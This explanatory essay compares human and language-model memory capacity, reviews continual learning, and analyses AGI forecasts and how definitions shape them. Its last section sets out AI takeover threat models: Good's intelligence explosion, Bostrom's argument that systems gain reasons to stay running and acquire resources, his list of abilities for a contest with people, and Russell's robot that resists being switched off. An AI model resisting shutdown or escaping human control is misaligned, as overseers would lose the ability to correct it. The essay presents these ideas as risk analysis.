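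Cook gives several reasons to doubt that lasting memories are stored in synapses. Most of the small spines that carry synapses in the hippocampus, a part of the brain important for memory, disappear and regrow within about two weeks, yet memories can last a lifetime. Fruit fly larvae that have learned to avoid a smell still avoid it as adults, although the relevant synapses break down during metamorphosis. Cook speculates that cells store memories through patterns of gene activity in the nucleus, in which case counting synapses would not measure the brain's memory capacity.

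A much lower figure comes from how fast people take in information. At the disputed rate of 10 bits per second, a person who never slept or forgot anything would take in this much in a century:

10 bits/s × 3.2 × 10⁹ s ≈ 3 × 10¹⁰ bits, or just under 4 gigabytes

This figure is less than a ten-thousandth of the upper bound based on synapses. It limits what a person could learn deliberately, but not what the nervous system picks up unconsciously, such as how to balance on a bicycle.

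In a 1986 paper, the psychologist Thomas Landauer used experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words and music, and were later tested on what they remembered. Many tests let them choose between possible answers, so even a vague memory counted. People retained roughly one or two bits for each second of study. After allowing for forgetting, Landauer estimated that an adult's memory contains about 10⁹ bits, or 125 megabytes. This is probably the best of these figures for what people can consciously recall or recognise, though it extrapolates from short experiments to a whole lifetime.

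### How much a model can store

The equivalent measurement is easier for a language model because researchers can control all of its training data. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small networks from scratch on random tokens. Random data has no patterns, so a network can predict it better than chance only by memorising it.

Each token was one of 2,048 equally likely possibilities, which makes 11 bits, and each sequence had 64 tokens, or 704 bits. After training, the researchers added up the network's surprisal over all the sequences. The total is the number of bits someone would still need to reconstruct the data with the network's help. The rest is what the network memorised:

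memorised bits = 704 × N − total surprisal

N is the number of sequences. A network that has memorised nothing still needs all 704 bits for each sequence, so its result is zero. The researchers used larger and larger datasets until the result stopped rising, and took the highest value as the network's capacity. One network with 6.86 million weights reached 25.1 million bits, enough for about 35,700 complete sequences. That is 3.65 bits per weight, and the figure for the whole family of networks was about 3.6.

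With each weight stored in 16 bits, the average capacity was 3.51 bits per weight, so most of the space in the file did not hold memorised data. Using 32 bits raised the average only to 3.83. All these figures are lower bounds, because training may not find the weights that would memorise the most.

If the ratio of 3.6 bits per weight holds for larger models, one with a trillion weights could memorise about 3.6 × 10¹² bits, or 450 gigabytes. This is a long extrapolation, because the largest network measured had only 20 million weights. The ratio is also lower for facts than for random strings. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) found that models could store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per weight when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and 0.7 bits when the weights were compressed to 4 bits each. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the results for random strings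 and facts into a range of 2 to 4 bits per weight.

| Estimate | Bits | What it measures | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Synapses in a brain, 5 bits each | 5 × 10¹⁴ | Storage space if every synapse is independent | How much of the space holds memories, and any memory outside synapses |
| 10 bits per second for a century | 3 × 10¹⁰ | The most a person could deliberately take in | Sleep, forgetting and unconscious learning |
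| Landauer's experiments | 10⁹ | What adults can show they remember | Physical skills and anything the tests could not detect |
| A trillion weights, random strings | 3.6 × 10¹² | Room for exact memorisation | General rules, and whether the model can use what it stores |
| A trillion weights, facts | 2 × 10¹² | Room for facts after much repetition | Facts that the training data rarely mentions |

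A trillion-weight model's capacity is therefore less than 1% of the upper bound for a brain, but more than a hundred times what a person could deliberately take in over a century. The model's capacity is also 3,600 times Landauer's figure. That ratio fits Hinton's remark that chatbots know thousands of times more than any one person, but it compares what a model could store with what people actually remember.

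Capacity is also a poor guide to how well a model can reason. Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion weights could memorise about 29 billion bits at 3.6 bits per weight. Its training text had 15 trillion tokens, or about 60 trillion bits at 4 bits per token, so the model could have memorised no more than one bit in 2,000 of that text. Instead, it had to learn patterns that apply to many sentences. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues found in experiments with real text that networks memorised until they were full and only then began to predict new text better.

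### Exact copies

A model with a trillion weights at 16 bits each takes up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary disk. Anyone who has the file can make an exact copy with all the original's skills. Training a second surgeon takes as many years as training the first, whereas a company that has a model needs only the hardware to run another copy.

A model can also run as many copies at once. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes the model as able to coordinate hundreds of subagents, and sometimes more than a thousand, each a separately running model with its own part of the work. An operator can also copy a model in the middle of a task, along with everything in its context window, and have the copies try different approaches, which nobody can do with a person.

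Copying a model also copies its faults. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes and to miss them in each other's work, whereas surgeons trained in different places have different weaknesses. The copies can also all become unavailable at once, as happened in 2026 when Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5 and its customers could not turn to another copy.

Copying an AI system increases how much work it can do, but does not widen the range of jobs it can learn, because each copy has the same limits as the original.

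### Why models forget when they learn

A released model's weights stay fixed, so it loses whatever it worked out in a conversation when the conversation ends. This is why GPT-5 scored zero for storing new long-term memories. The knowledge in the weights also goes out of date. OpenAI gives 30 April 2026 as the cut-off for Astra's knowledge, more than four months before the model's release.

The obvious remedy is to keep training the model on what it encounters, but this tends to destroy older skills. A network with only two weights shows why:

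output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Suppose the network has learned to give 2 for the input (1, 1), with both weights equal to 1. It now has to learn to give 3 for the input (1, 0). Training changes only w₁, because w₂ is multiplied by zero and has no effect on the error. When w₁ reaches 3, the network gives the right output for the new input, but the old input now gives 4. Weights of 3 and −1 would give the right output for both, but training on the new task alone leaves w₂ at 1.

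Large networks can also lose old skills when trained on new ones, because the skills share many weights and nothing in the new training data protects the old ones. Researchers have called this catastrophic forgetting since the late 1980s. People forget too, but learning accountancy does not usually make them worse at French. Korteling and colleagues note that, without use, people's knowledge fades much faster than their physical skills.

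Training on both tasks together would solve the two-weight example, and mixing subjects largely prevented the damage in Yang and colleagues' experiments. But mixing requires developers to keep all the old data and repeat much of the old training for each update. That is reasonable for a release every few months, but it would take far too much computation to do after every conversation.

### Notes, retrieval and long contexts

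Most products therefore leave the weights unchanged and store new information as text. The model can write notes to a file and read them when it starts the next task. In a retrieval system, software searches a collection of documents for passages related to the user's request and puts them into the context window. If the material is short enough, the user can keep all of it in the context window.

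Notes can help a model a great deal, though the benefit depends partly on how well the model writes and uses them. When Anthropic gave its models a permanent file for notes while they played the card game *Slay the Spire*, the file improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as that of an earlier model, Opus 4.8. Notes also have an advantage over human memory, because any number of copies of a model can read the same file.

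Using a long context in place of memory is expensive. According to *You don't need long context* (2026), a token late in a long context can cost up to seven times as much to produce as an early one. The paper recommends frequent compaction, in which the model replaces its past work with a summary, and reports little or no loss of accuracy on a broad range of long tasks. Astra was also cheaper to run on ARC-AGI-3 with a set-up that kept its earlier reasoning. The software developer Simon Willison reports that this set-up cost $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the standard one.

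However, summaries can lose important details. OpenAI gives the example of a programmer's assistant that forgets why an earlier fix failed. In Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, Astra can instead keep notes from one context window to the next and search earlier windows for anything the notes omit.

Reynolds argues that long contexts and retrieval let a system "fake persistence", and proposes a test of durable learning in which an examiner teaches the system something, then tests it in a later session without notes or documents. This is a good test of whether the system itself has learned, but too strict a test of whether it can do a job, since people also rely on notes at work. Whether notes can replace practice is a harder question. A note can record a customer's name, but reading a page of advice about diagnosing X-rays does not give someone a radiologist's skill.

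### Continual learning in 2026

Continual learning means adding knowledge and skills over time without losing old ones. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight methods, mostly on one model with 8 billion weights. Some methods changed the weights, and others changed only the instructions in the context window or added a compressed form of the new material. No method was good at everything.

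In one experiment the model learned three unrelated tasks in turn: using software tools, answering questions about finance and answering questions about biology. A method that rewrote the model's instructions improved its finance score by almost 40%, but nearly all of the gain disappeared after the biology stage. Rewriting instructions can therefore erase old skills, as retraining can. Only self-distillation left the model at or above its starting level on all three tasks. This method trains the model on new material while keeping its answers close to those of its previous version.

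Self-distillation did badly when facts changed. The researchers took four monthly snapshots of Wikipedia and tested the model on facts that had changed and facts that had not. On a scale from 0 to 1, its score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. Rewriting the instructions worked best for the changed facts but also made the model worse on others. A form of reinforcement learning avoided this trade-off, though its average gain was only 1.6 points. It did poorly at predicting share prices from company reports, where the feedback was unreliable.

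The test closest to everyday use involved chains of tasks in an email program, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to a message. Notes from earlier attempts raised a 32-billion-weight model's success on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%, but its success on ten-step chains remained close to zero. Larger models may do better, but these results suggest that a system needs several ways of learning and a means of choosing between them.

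Continual learning already works in narrower systems. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, studied models that predict machine failures at the engineering company Bosch. Over five years the models had to cover 25 product configurations, and the machines produced too much data to keep it all for retraining. Continual learning reduced cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with other methods. The task stayed the same, so the models' problem was much easier than learning a new profession.

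Companies have begun to sell something similar for language models. Inc. Russia reports that the startup Trajectory collects feedback on how an open model performs in a customer's software and automatically retrains the model on that feedback. Its customers include Harvey, which uses the service to teach models the finer points of contract analysis.

One way to limit the damage from such retraining is to freeze the original weights and train a small set of extra ones, called an adapter. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured a capacity of at least 2 bits per adapter weight in one model. An adapter with 100 million weights could memorise about 200 million bits, a fifth of Landauer's estimate for an adult. Capacity is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle to giving each user's model a lasting memory. It is harder to add the right information without disturbing what is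 already stored.

A model may eventually be able to make such changes itself. In November 2026 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had Astra edit a small language model's weights directly. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that Astra changed 0.016% of the weights and raised the model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. Fazl Barez of Oxford University told the Hindustan Times (*AI models can tinker with one another's brains*) that Astra could probably do this only because its training included earlier experiments by people. The models it edited were also thousands of times smaller than Astra.

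Later that month, a team led from the University of Illinois had a model edit its own 27 billion weights. Its best edit raised its accuracy on new mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%, according to The Rio Times. Three smaller versions either made no edit or made edits that broke them. Each session started from the original weights, so the improvements did not accumulate.

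## How the goal shapes forecasts of when it will be reached

AI that can do AI research might arrive long before AI that can do a nurse's job, yet people use "AGI" in forecasts of both. This difference in definition accounts for some of the gap between forecasts of 2027 and forecasts of 2050 or later, and the rest comes from disagreement about how fast AI will improve.

### What the founders dated

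In 1960, Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. In the passage that Muehlhauser quotes, Simon also used comparative advantage to forecast which work people would still do. Suppose a machine types ten times as fast as a typist but digs only twice as fast as a labourer. As long as machines are scarce, a company gains more by using them to type and paying people to dig. Simon expected people in 1980 to keep some rough manual work, some kinds of problem solving, and services that depend on meeting face to face. His technical forecast was wrong, since no machine in 1980 could do most office jobs. He was right that people would still have jobs, but mainly because the machines were so limited.

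Minsky's forecasts were vaguer. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), published in *Fortune*, reported his prediction that computers would be smarter than people in many ways within thirty years. A defender could say that calculators and chess programs made this true. In 1967 Minsky went further, writing that within a generation "few compartments of intellect" would remain beyond machines. This forecast had clearly failed by the late 1990s.

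The most extreme forecast is probably not genuine. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away. It would read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight, a broader range of abilities than most current definitions of AGI include. Minsky denied the quotation at the time and later called it made up. Muehlhauser found other reasons to distrust the article. The journalist, Brad Darrach, called Turing "Ronald" and described a robot hurrying from office to office, though one of its builders said nobody had ever demonstrated it for Darrach.

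Other researchers expected a much longer wait. In 1961 John Pierce, an executive director of research at Bell Labs, listened to Minsky bet on what computers would eventually do and asked, "Will I live so long?" In the earliest survey Muehlhauser found, from 1972, 67 British and American computer scientists estimated when computers would show adult human-level intelligence. 27% expected it within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years. The largest group expected it after 2022, which still looks reasonable. The founders' reputation for overconfidence comes mostly from a few people who published dates. Muehlhauser notes that most early papers gave no date, and that sceptics may have had less reason to write one down.

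### All tasks or all occupations

The research project AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016, and its results show how much the wording of a question can matter. It asks separately about high-level machine intelligence and full automation of labour. The first is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The second is reached when every occupation is automatable. For the first question, AI Impacts told respondents to consider what is feasible rather than what society would adopt, and to ignore cases where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

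Half of the participants gave the number of years until they expected a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of the first milestone. The other half gave the probability of reaching it within 10, 20 and 40 years. AI Impacts fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. If one researcher gives an 80% chance by 2047 and another gives 20%, the average for that year is 50%. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, warns that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement, so the published date depends partly on the analyst's choices.

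| Survey | Researchers | Even chance of doing all tasks | Even chance of automating all occupations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 100 years away |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The 2016 figure for occupations is the median answer in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives the 2022 and 2023 figures for occupations. The Hungarian business site Portfolio gives both dates for the newest round in its article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

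The two columns are hard to reconcile because an occupation is made up of tasks, so if machines can do every task by 2042, they can also do every occupation by then. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) says the date for occupations is later because full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. But the question was about when occupations could be automated, so slow adoption should make no difference. Perhaps people think of something small and well defined when they read "task", and of a surgeon or a head teacher when they read "occupation". According to Portfolio, the researchers behind the survey don't know why the gap is so large.

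AI Impacts published the newest round of its survey in September 2026, 21 months after the researchers answered. Only about 10% of the people it invited replied, and staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts sampled from.

### A panel's date for a precise milestone

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and judge forecasts, runs a regular panel of AI experts and superforecasters, generalists with strong records of prediction. In April and May 2026 it asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

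- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile of 2025 on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047. These dates leave out the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century. With that included, the experts' overall chance does not reach 50% until roughly 2057.

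The word "every" makes this milestone much harder to reach. If AI could do accountancy by 2030 but psychotherapy only by 2050, the milestone would be reached in 2050 at the earliest. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *My AI Opinions* defines AGI as AI intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge-work jobs, so AI could meet the definition without being able to do the hardest 10%. The post gives an even chance of reaching that level by 2034.

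Definitions don't fully explain the differences between forecasts. The panel's milestone leaves out physical work and tolerates some failures, so it should be easier to reach than doing every task better and more cheaply than people. Yet the panel's date is eight years later than the one AI Impacts got from the researchers it surveyed. The gap could come from differences in who was asked or in how the questions were worded.

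*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports an Anthropic survey that compares the same people's expectations of two milestones by 2030. Of the Anthropic staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery, and just over half expected it to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work. Among the American public, 39% expected AI to be capable of the discovery, while only 5% of workers expected it to be able to do that much of their job. Both groups seem to find a single brilliant result easier to imagine than a machine that can do most of their ordinary work.

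### Dating one job first

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research, starts from one occupation instead, that of AI researcher. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) forecasts when a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will arrive. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. All the forecasters expect it in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that before 2028 AI will outdo top experts at virtually all tasks and be able to automate all white-collar work.

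Their argument for moving from one job to nearly all others has five steps:

1. AI learns to do an AI company's programming so well that the company would rather lose its software engineers than its AI.
2. People still choose the ideas and experiments. Even without help, they would need only a moderate number of years, perhaps five, to get from such a programmer to AI that can do all of AI research. This estimate comes from a reader's defence of *AI 2027* on the newsletter Interconnects.
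3. They do have help, because the AI programmers carry out their experiments much faster, so the wait is shorter.
4. The resulting AI researchers improve AI itself, including its ability to do research, so each advance helps to produce the next.
5. They use this faster progress to give AI the skills it still lacks, from law to accountancy.

Some forecasters expect general-purpose AI to come last, developed by a narrower AI system. This is a version of I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion, and more than one group holds it. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and write that many in the field expect AI to have a greater effect than any earlier technology because it could automate its own development.

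The last step is the least certain. An AI researcher can test a new training method on a benchmark overnight, but may have to wait months to find out whether a system's legal advice held up in court. If a skill requires practice in a particular workplace, better research will not replace that practice unless it also gives systems lasting memory. The Astral Codex Ten post lists memory among the reasons to expect later dates.

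### The evidence for a feedback loop

The main reason for the new forecast was a report by METR, a research group that measures AI abilities. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone. The figure fits if the 80% is used as an exponent, since 2^0.8 is about 1.7. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

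They then estimated when the superhuman researcher would arrive in several ways:

| What they extended into the future | Date |
| --- | --- |
| Models' skill at choosing research ideas and experiments, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| The speed-up that staff report from using AI | Mid-2028 |
| The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| The growth in speed-up per point on Epoch AI's index of capabilities | July or December 2027 |
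| The group's full model, given a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The methods share much of their evidence, so the close agreement between these dates is less reassuring than it looks. Several rely on data from Anthropic, and METR's estimate was the largest influence on the forecast. That estimate is difficult to check. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, which then redacted the most important evidence as proprietary. METR measured progress by scores on well-specified tests, so the doubling may not extend to less clearly defined work. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much.

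The group's dates have also moved a great deal. Its December 2025 model put automated programming in May 2031 and superintelligence in July 2034, according to Isshiki's *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that by the spring of 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, had moved his own date for automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group now expects the harder milestone, automated research, in 2027. Swings this large suggest that no single year deserves much confidence, even though forecasters should change their minds when the evidence changes. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the commentator thezvi accepts much of the new evidence but still puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%.

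AI companies have already handed over much of the routine work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase in November 2026. OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of AI effort for every workday of human labour. These figures measure how much work AI does, which may overstate its contribution to progress because agents are cheap enough to try ideas that no manager would assign to a person.

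Speeding up human work also has a limited effect on research, because researchers have to wait for computers to run experiments. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, five of human work and five of running experiments. If AI makes the human work ten times faster, the project takes five and a half weeks, making it only 1.8 times as fast. Even if the human work took no time, the project would be only twice as fast. This is why Lifland and colleagues stress that making overall progress 1.7 times as fast is much more impressive than making employees 1.7 times as productive. The productivity gain alone would make this project only 1.26 times as fast.

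A system that chooses better experiments could also reduce the waiting. Lifland and colleagues call this skill research taste and base much of their forecast on it. If AI could get the same findings from half as many experiments, the five weeks of experiments in the ten-week example would shrink to two and a half, and the whole project would take three weeks instead of ten.

A superhuman researcher would need to be good at both choosing experiments and inventing new methods. A model might need very few experiments to investigate a problem that someone else had set, and still be unable to invent a training method as good as the best recent human one.

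AI does not seem to have reached that level by late 2026. According to thezvi's summary of the debate, AI research still needs people because they have better ideas and research taste. In the median run of the AI Futures Project's full model, AI's estimated research taste in September 2026 only matched that of a median researcher. In Epoch AI's trials on its employees' work, AI did worse at tasks that required judgment than at well-defined ones such as coding.

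Experts outside the AI Futures Project also disagree about how much difference automated research would make. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it made in the six from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among superforecasters. Even for scenarios in which AI outperforms people on month-long research projects, estimates rose only to 18%.

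The AI Futures Project expects AI to outdo top experts at virtually all tasks more than twenty years before 2050, the panel's date for outdoing a 90th-percentile professional. The project's milestone is the harder one, so definitions alone don't explain the gap. Part of it may be because the panel answered six months before METR's report, but the main disagreement is probably over whether AI research will speed itself up enough to make the remaining jobs easy.

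### How long a task AI can finish

Many forecasts, including earlier ones by the AI Futures Project, rely on METR's measurements of task length. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks and has AI models attempt the same ones. It then fits a curve to each model's results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and b describes how sharply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon, h, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR also reports the length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time, which is always shorter. If b is 1, this 80% horizon is a quarter of h. Both horizons are measured in human working time, so a model with a three-hour horizon may finish a three-hour task in minutes.

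When METR plots the horizons against the models' release dates, they grow roughly exponentially. A forecaster can extend the trend with a simple formula:

future horizon = present horizon × 2^(months ahead / doubling time)

In May 2026, METR estimated that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. In its spring update, the AI Futures Project shortened its estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. At the revised rate, the horizon would reach eight hours around November 2026 and a working month of 167 hours between April and July 2028. With a doubling time of 5.5 months, it would reach a working month at the end of 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected much slower growth. The median date for an eight-hour horizon was 2030 among its experts and 2028 among its superforecasters.

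Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledge that nobody knows which task horizon would let AI replace programmers, or whether any finite one would. A programmer's job includes deciding what to build and remembering why colleagues rejected an earlier design, and succeeding at longer and longer separate tasks may never give AI these abilities. Forecasters also disagree about whether the horizon will double faster over time, which can shift the forecast date considerably.

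The horizon has a more basic limit as a measure of breadth, because all the tasks involve software. A model could reach a horizon of a month without getting any better at teaching or nursing. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) studied a wider range of work in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. They drew more than 6,000 text-based tasks from the US government's descriptions of occupations and collected over 60,000 ratings by experienced workers of how well AI did them. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, models succeeded about 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70% by the third quarter of 2025. Progress was gradual and spread across many kinds of task, rather than sudden and limited to a few.

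If that trend continues, Mertens and colleagues expect AI to complete most text-based tasks with 88–97% success by 2030. This is good evidence of growing breadth, but they count work of minimally sufficient quality as success, which is far below the panel's standard of a 90th-percentile professional. They also included only tasks that a language model could attempt in text. A forecaster can therefore consistently expect AI to succeed at most text-based tasks by 2030 and to reach AGI, by the panel's definition, decades later.

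### Too much optimism, then too little

Forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress, the opposite of the founders' mistake, which is often used as a reason to doubt early dates. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts, including Todd's own, with what happened.

| Forecast | Expected | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
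| Todd: best score on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd: best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by the end of 2026 | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Most forecasters: METR's 80% horizon by the end of 2026 | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| Superforecasters: combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
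| AI researchers: AI solves a problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, and AI experts did somewhat better. It was mainly company leaders who expected too much, and only slightly. Todd suggests that anyone who took the leaders' predictions for the next six months and allowed six to 18 months instead would have done well. The mathematics forecast came from the same December 2024 survey that gave 2042 as the date for all tasks, so that date may also be too late.

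Todd gives two reasons for the mistakes. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether this would last, so many forecasts fell between the old trend and the new one. Todd had also misread low benchmark scores. A rise from 2% to 4% represents about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, though it looks trivial. The panel's experts were even further off on LiveCodeBench Pro than Todd. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the experts' median forecast for the benchmark's hardest problems was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, but GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set soon after the survey closed.

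Forecasts can be wrong even when the goal is specific. In 1957, Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. He stood by this forecast in 1964, but Deep Blue did not beat Kasparov until thirty years after Simon's deadline. The founders had a theory of thinking and a few demonstrations, but no series of measurements to extend. Recent forecasters had such measurements and expected the trend to level off.

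The record therefore supports taking benchmark trends seriously, at least for a year or two ahead. It gives much less support for extrapolating from benchmarks to whole jobs. The founders went wrong in this way when they treated chess and theorem proving as steps towards everything else. The AI Futures Project makes a similar inference when it uses benchmark scores and staff reports to predict when a machine will replace the best researchers. It has far better data than Simon did, and its scenario, *AI 2027*, has been among the more accurate. The project estimates that events have moved 70–90% as fast as in the scenario.

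Forecasts about the wider economy have held up better than those about benchmarks. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by late 2026, and there has been none. The Astral Codex Ten post separately forecasts the delay between when AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and when it actually does half of them. It gives a 25% chance that the delay is under three years and a 50% chance that it is under ten.

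## How generality enters arguments about risk and regulation

Warnings that AI could escape human control are almost always about general-purpose systems. Stockfish beats every human at chess, but it poses no such danger because it can do nothing except choose chess moves. The argument that breadth increases the risk rests on five premises:

1. A general system can do AI research, so it can help to build a better system, which can do better research still.
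2. It can plan towards a goal with skills from many fields, such as hacking, persuasion and finance.
3. It acquires dangerous skills that its developers never asked for.
4. Nobody can list all its uses beforehand, so nobody can test them all.
5. It can replace people in most kinds of work, which leaves them with less power and less ability to check what it does.

Only the premise about replacing people requires anything close to full generality. Self-improvement requires one very strong skill, and planning across fields requires several. Any broadly trained system, even a mediocre one, can have unwanted skills and untestable uses.

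### Good's intelligence explosion

Muehlhauser quotes successive versions of I. J. Good's argument about self-improvement. In 1959 Good wrote that once a machine was good enough, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, people could put it to work designing a better one, and an "explosion" would follow. In 1962 he suggested starting with a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, enlarging it to the level of a baby Newton, educating it, and teaching it how it was built.

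I. J. Good gave his best-known version of the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of even the cleverest person. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines, and human intelligence would be left far behind. Good called the first such machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

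The 1965 version of the argument assumes a machine with complete generality but relies only on its ability to design AI. A machine that designed AI better than anyone would start the same process even if it could not write a letter or read a map. This is why the AI Futures Project can begin its forecast with a single occupation.

Even a fully automated research programme might not explode. According to Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, much depends on the returns to software research. Let r be the number of times AI software doubles in quality each time the total research effort doubles. If AI does all the research, and software that is twice as good does it twice as fast, then:

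time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/r − 1)

Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months. If r is 2, the next two take about 8.5 and 6 months, and progress keeps accelerating. If r is 1, every doubling takes 12 months. If r is 0.5, the next two take 24 and 48 months, so progress slows even though no one is holding it back. Eth and Davidson also consider two obstacles the formula leaves out: the computing power needed to discover better methods and the time it takes to train each new system.

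Evidence from 2026 shows the first part of the loop working. Anthropic reported that by August Claude was leading 26% of the company's model research and development, up from 1% in March. *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (CityNews, 2026) explains that this means Claude can do most of a given task from a general instruction, under human supervision. METR found no conclusive evidence of a major obstacle to further progress in the next year, but also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the key stages of training on its own (Știrile ProTV, *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare*). Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation would bring superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

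The main disagreement is over whether AI's improvements to AI will compound. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told CityNews that researchers have for years used each generation of models to write code for the next, and that attempts to have models improve AI by themselves had brought only minor gains. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* allows that automated research may just speed up the familiar kind of progress. In a joint paper, Hinton, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and others take the possibility of an intelligence explosion seriously enough to ask governments for emergency plans. They argue that full automation could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to the few thousand who now develop the most advanced models. But the Greek site InfoCom reports that they also accept that limited hardware,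 the difficulty of automating everything and diminishing returns could slow or prevent an explosion.

### Planning across domains

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the classic account of the danger from planning. He argued that a system of almost any intelligence could have almost any goal, so a highly intelligent one could pursue something as pointless as making paperclips. He also argued that very different goals require the same intermediate steps, because a system can reach almost any goal more easily if it stays in operation, keeps its goal unchanged, gains resources and becomes more capable.

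Stuart Russell, a co-author of the standard AI textbook, gives a simpler example in *Human Compatible* (2019). A robot whose only goal is to fetch the coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't fetch the coffee while it's off.

Breadth matters here because it gives a system the means to resist being switched off. Switching off a chess program would also prevent it from winning, but the program has no information about switches and no way to stop anyone from using one. A general system has been trained on text about switches, the people who operate them and the other computers it might run on. Bostrom listed six abilities that would matter most in a contest with people: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and earning money. He thought that a system with only the first could use it to acquire the rest,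 so in his account a system may begin with one strong skill and become broad later.

Russell's remedy is to change the goal, not to narrow the system. He wants machines to be uncertain about what people want and to learn it from their behaviour. In his example, a robot has a plan whose value to its owner could be anything from −40 to +60, with every value equally likely. Acting at once is worth 10 on average. If the robot waits for the owner's decision, the owner stops the plan in the 40% of cases where it is bad and gains 30 on average in the others:

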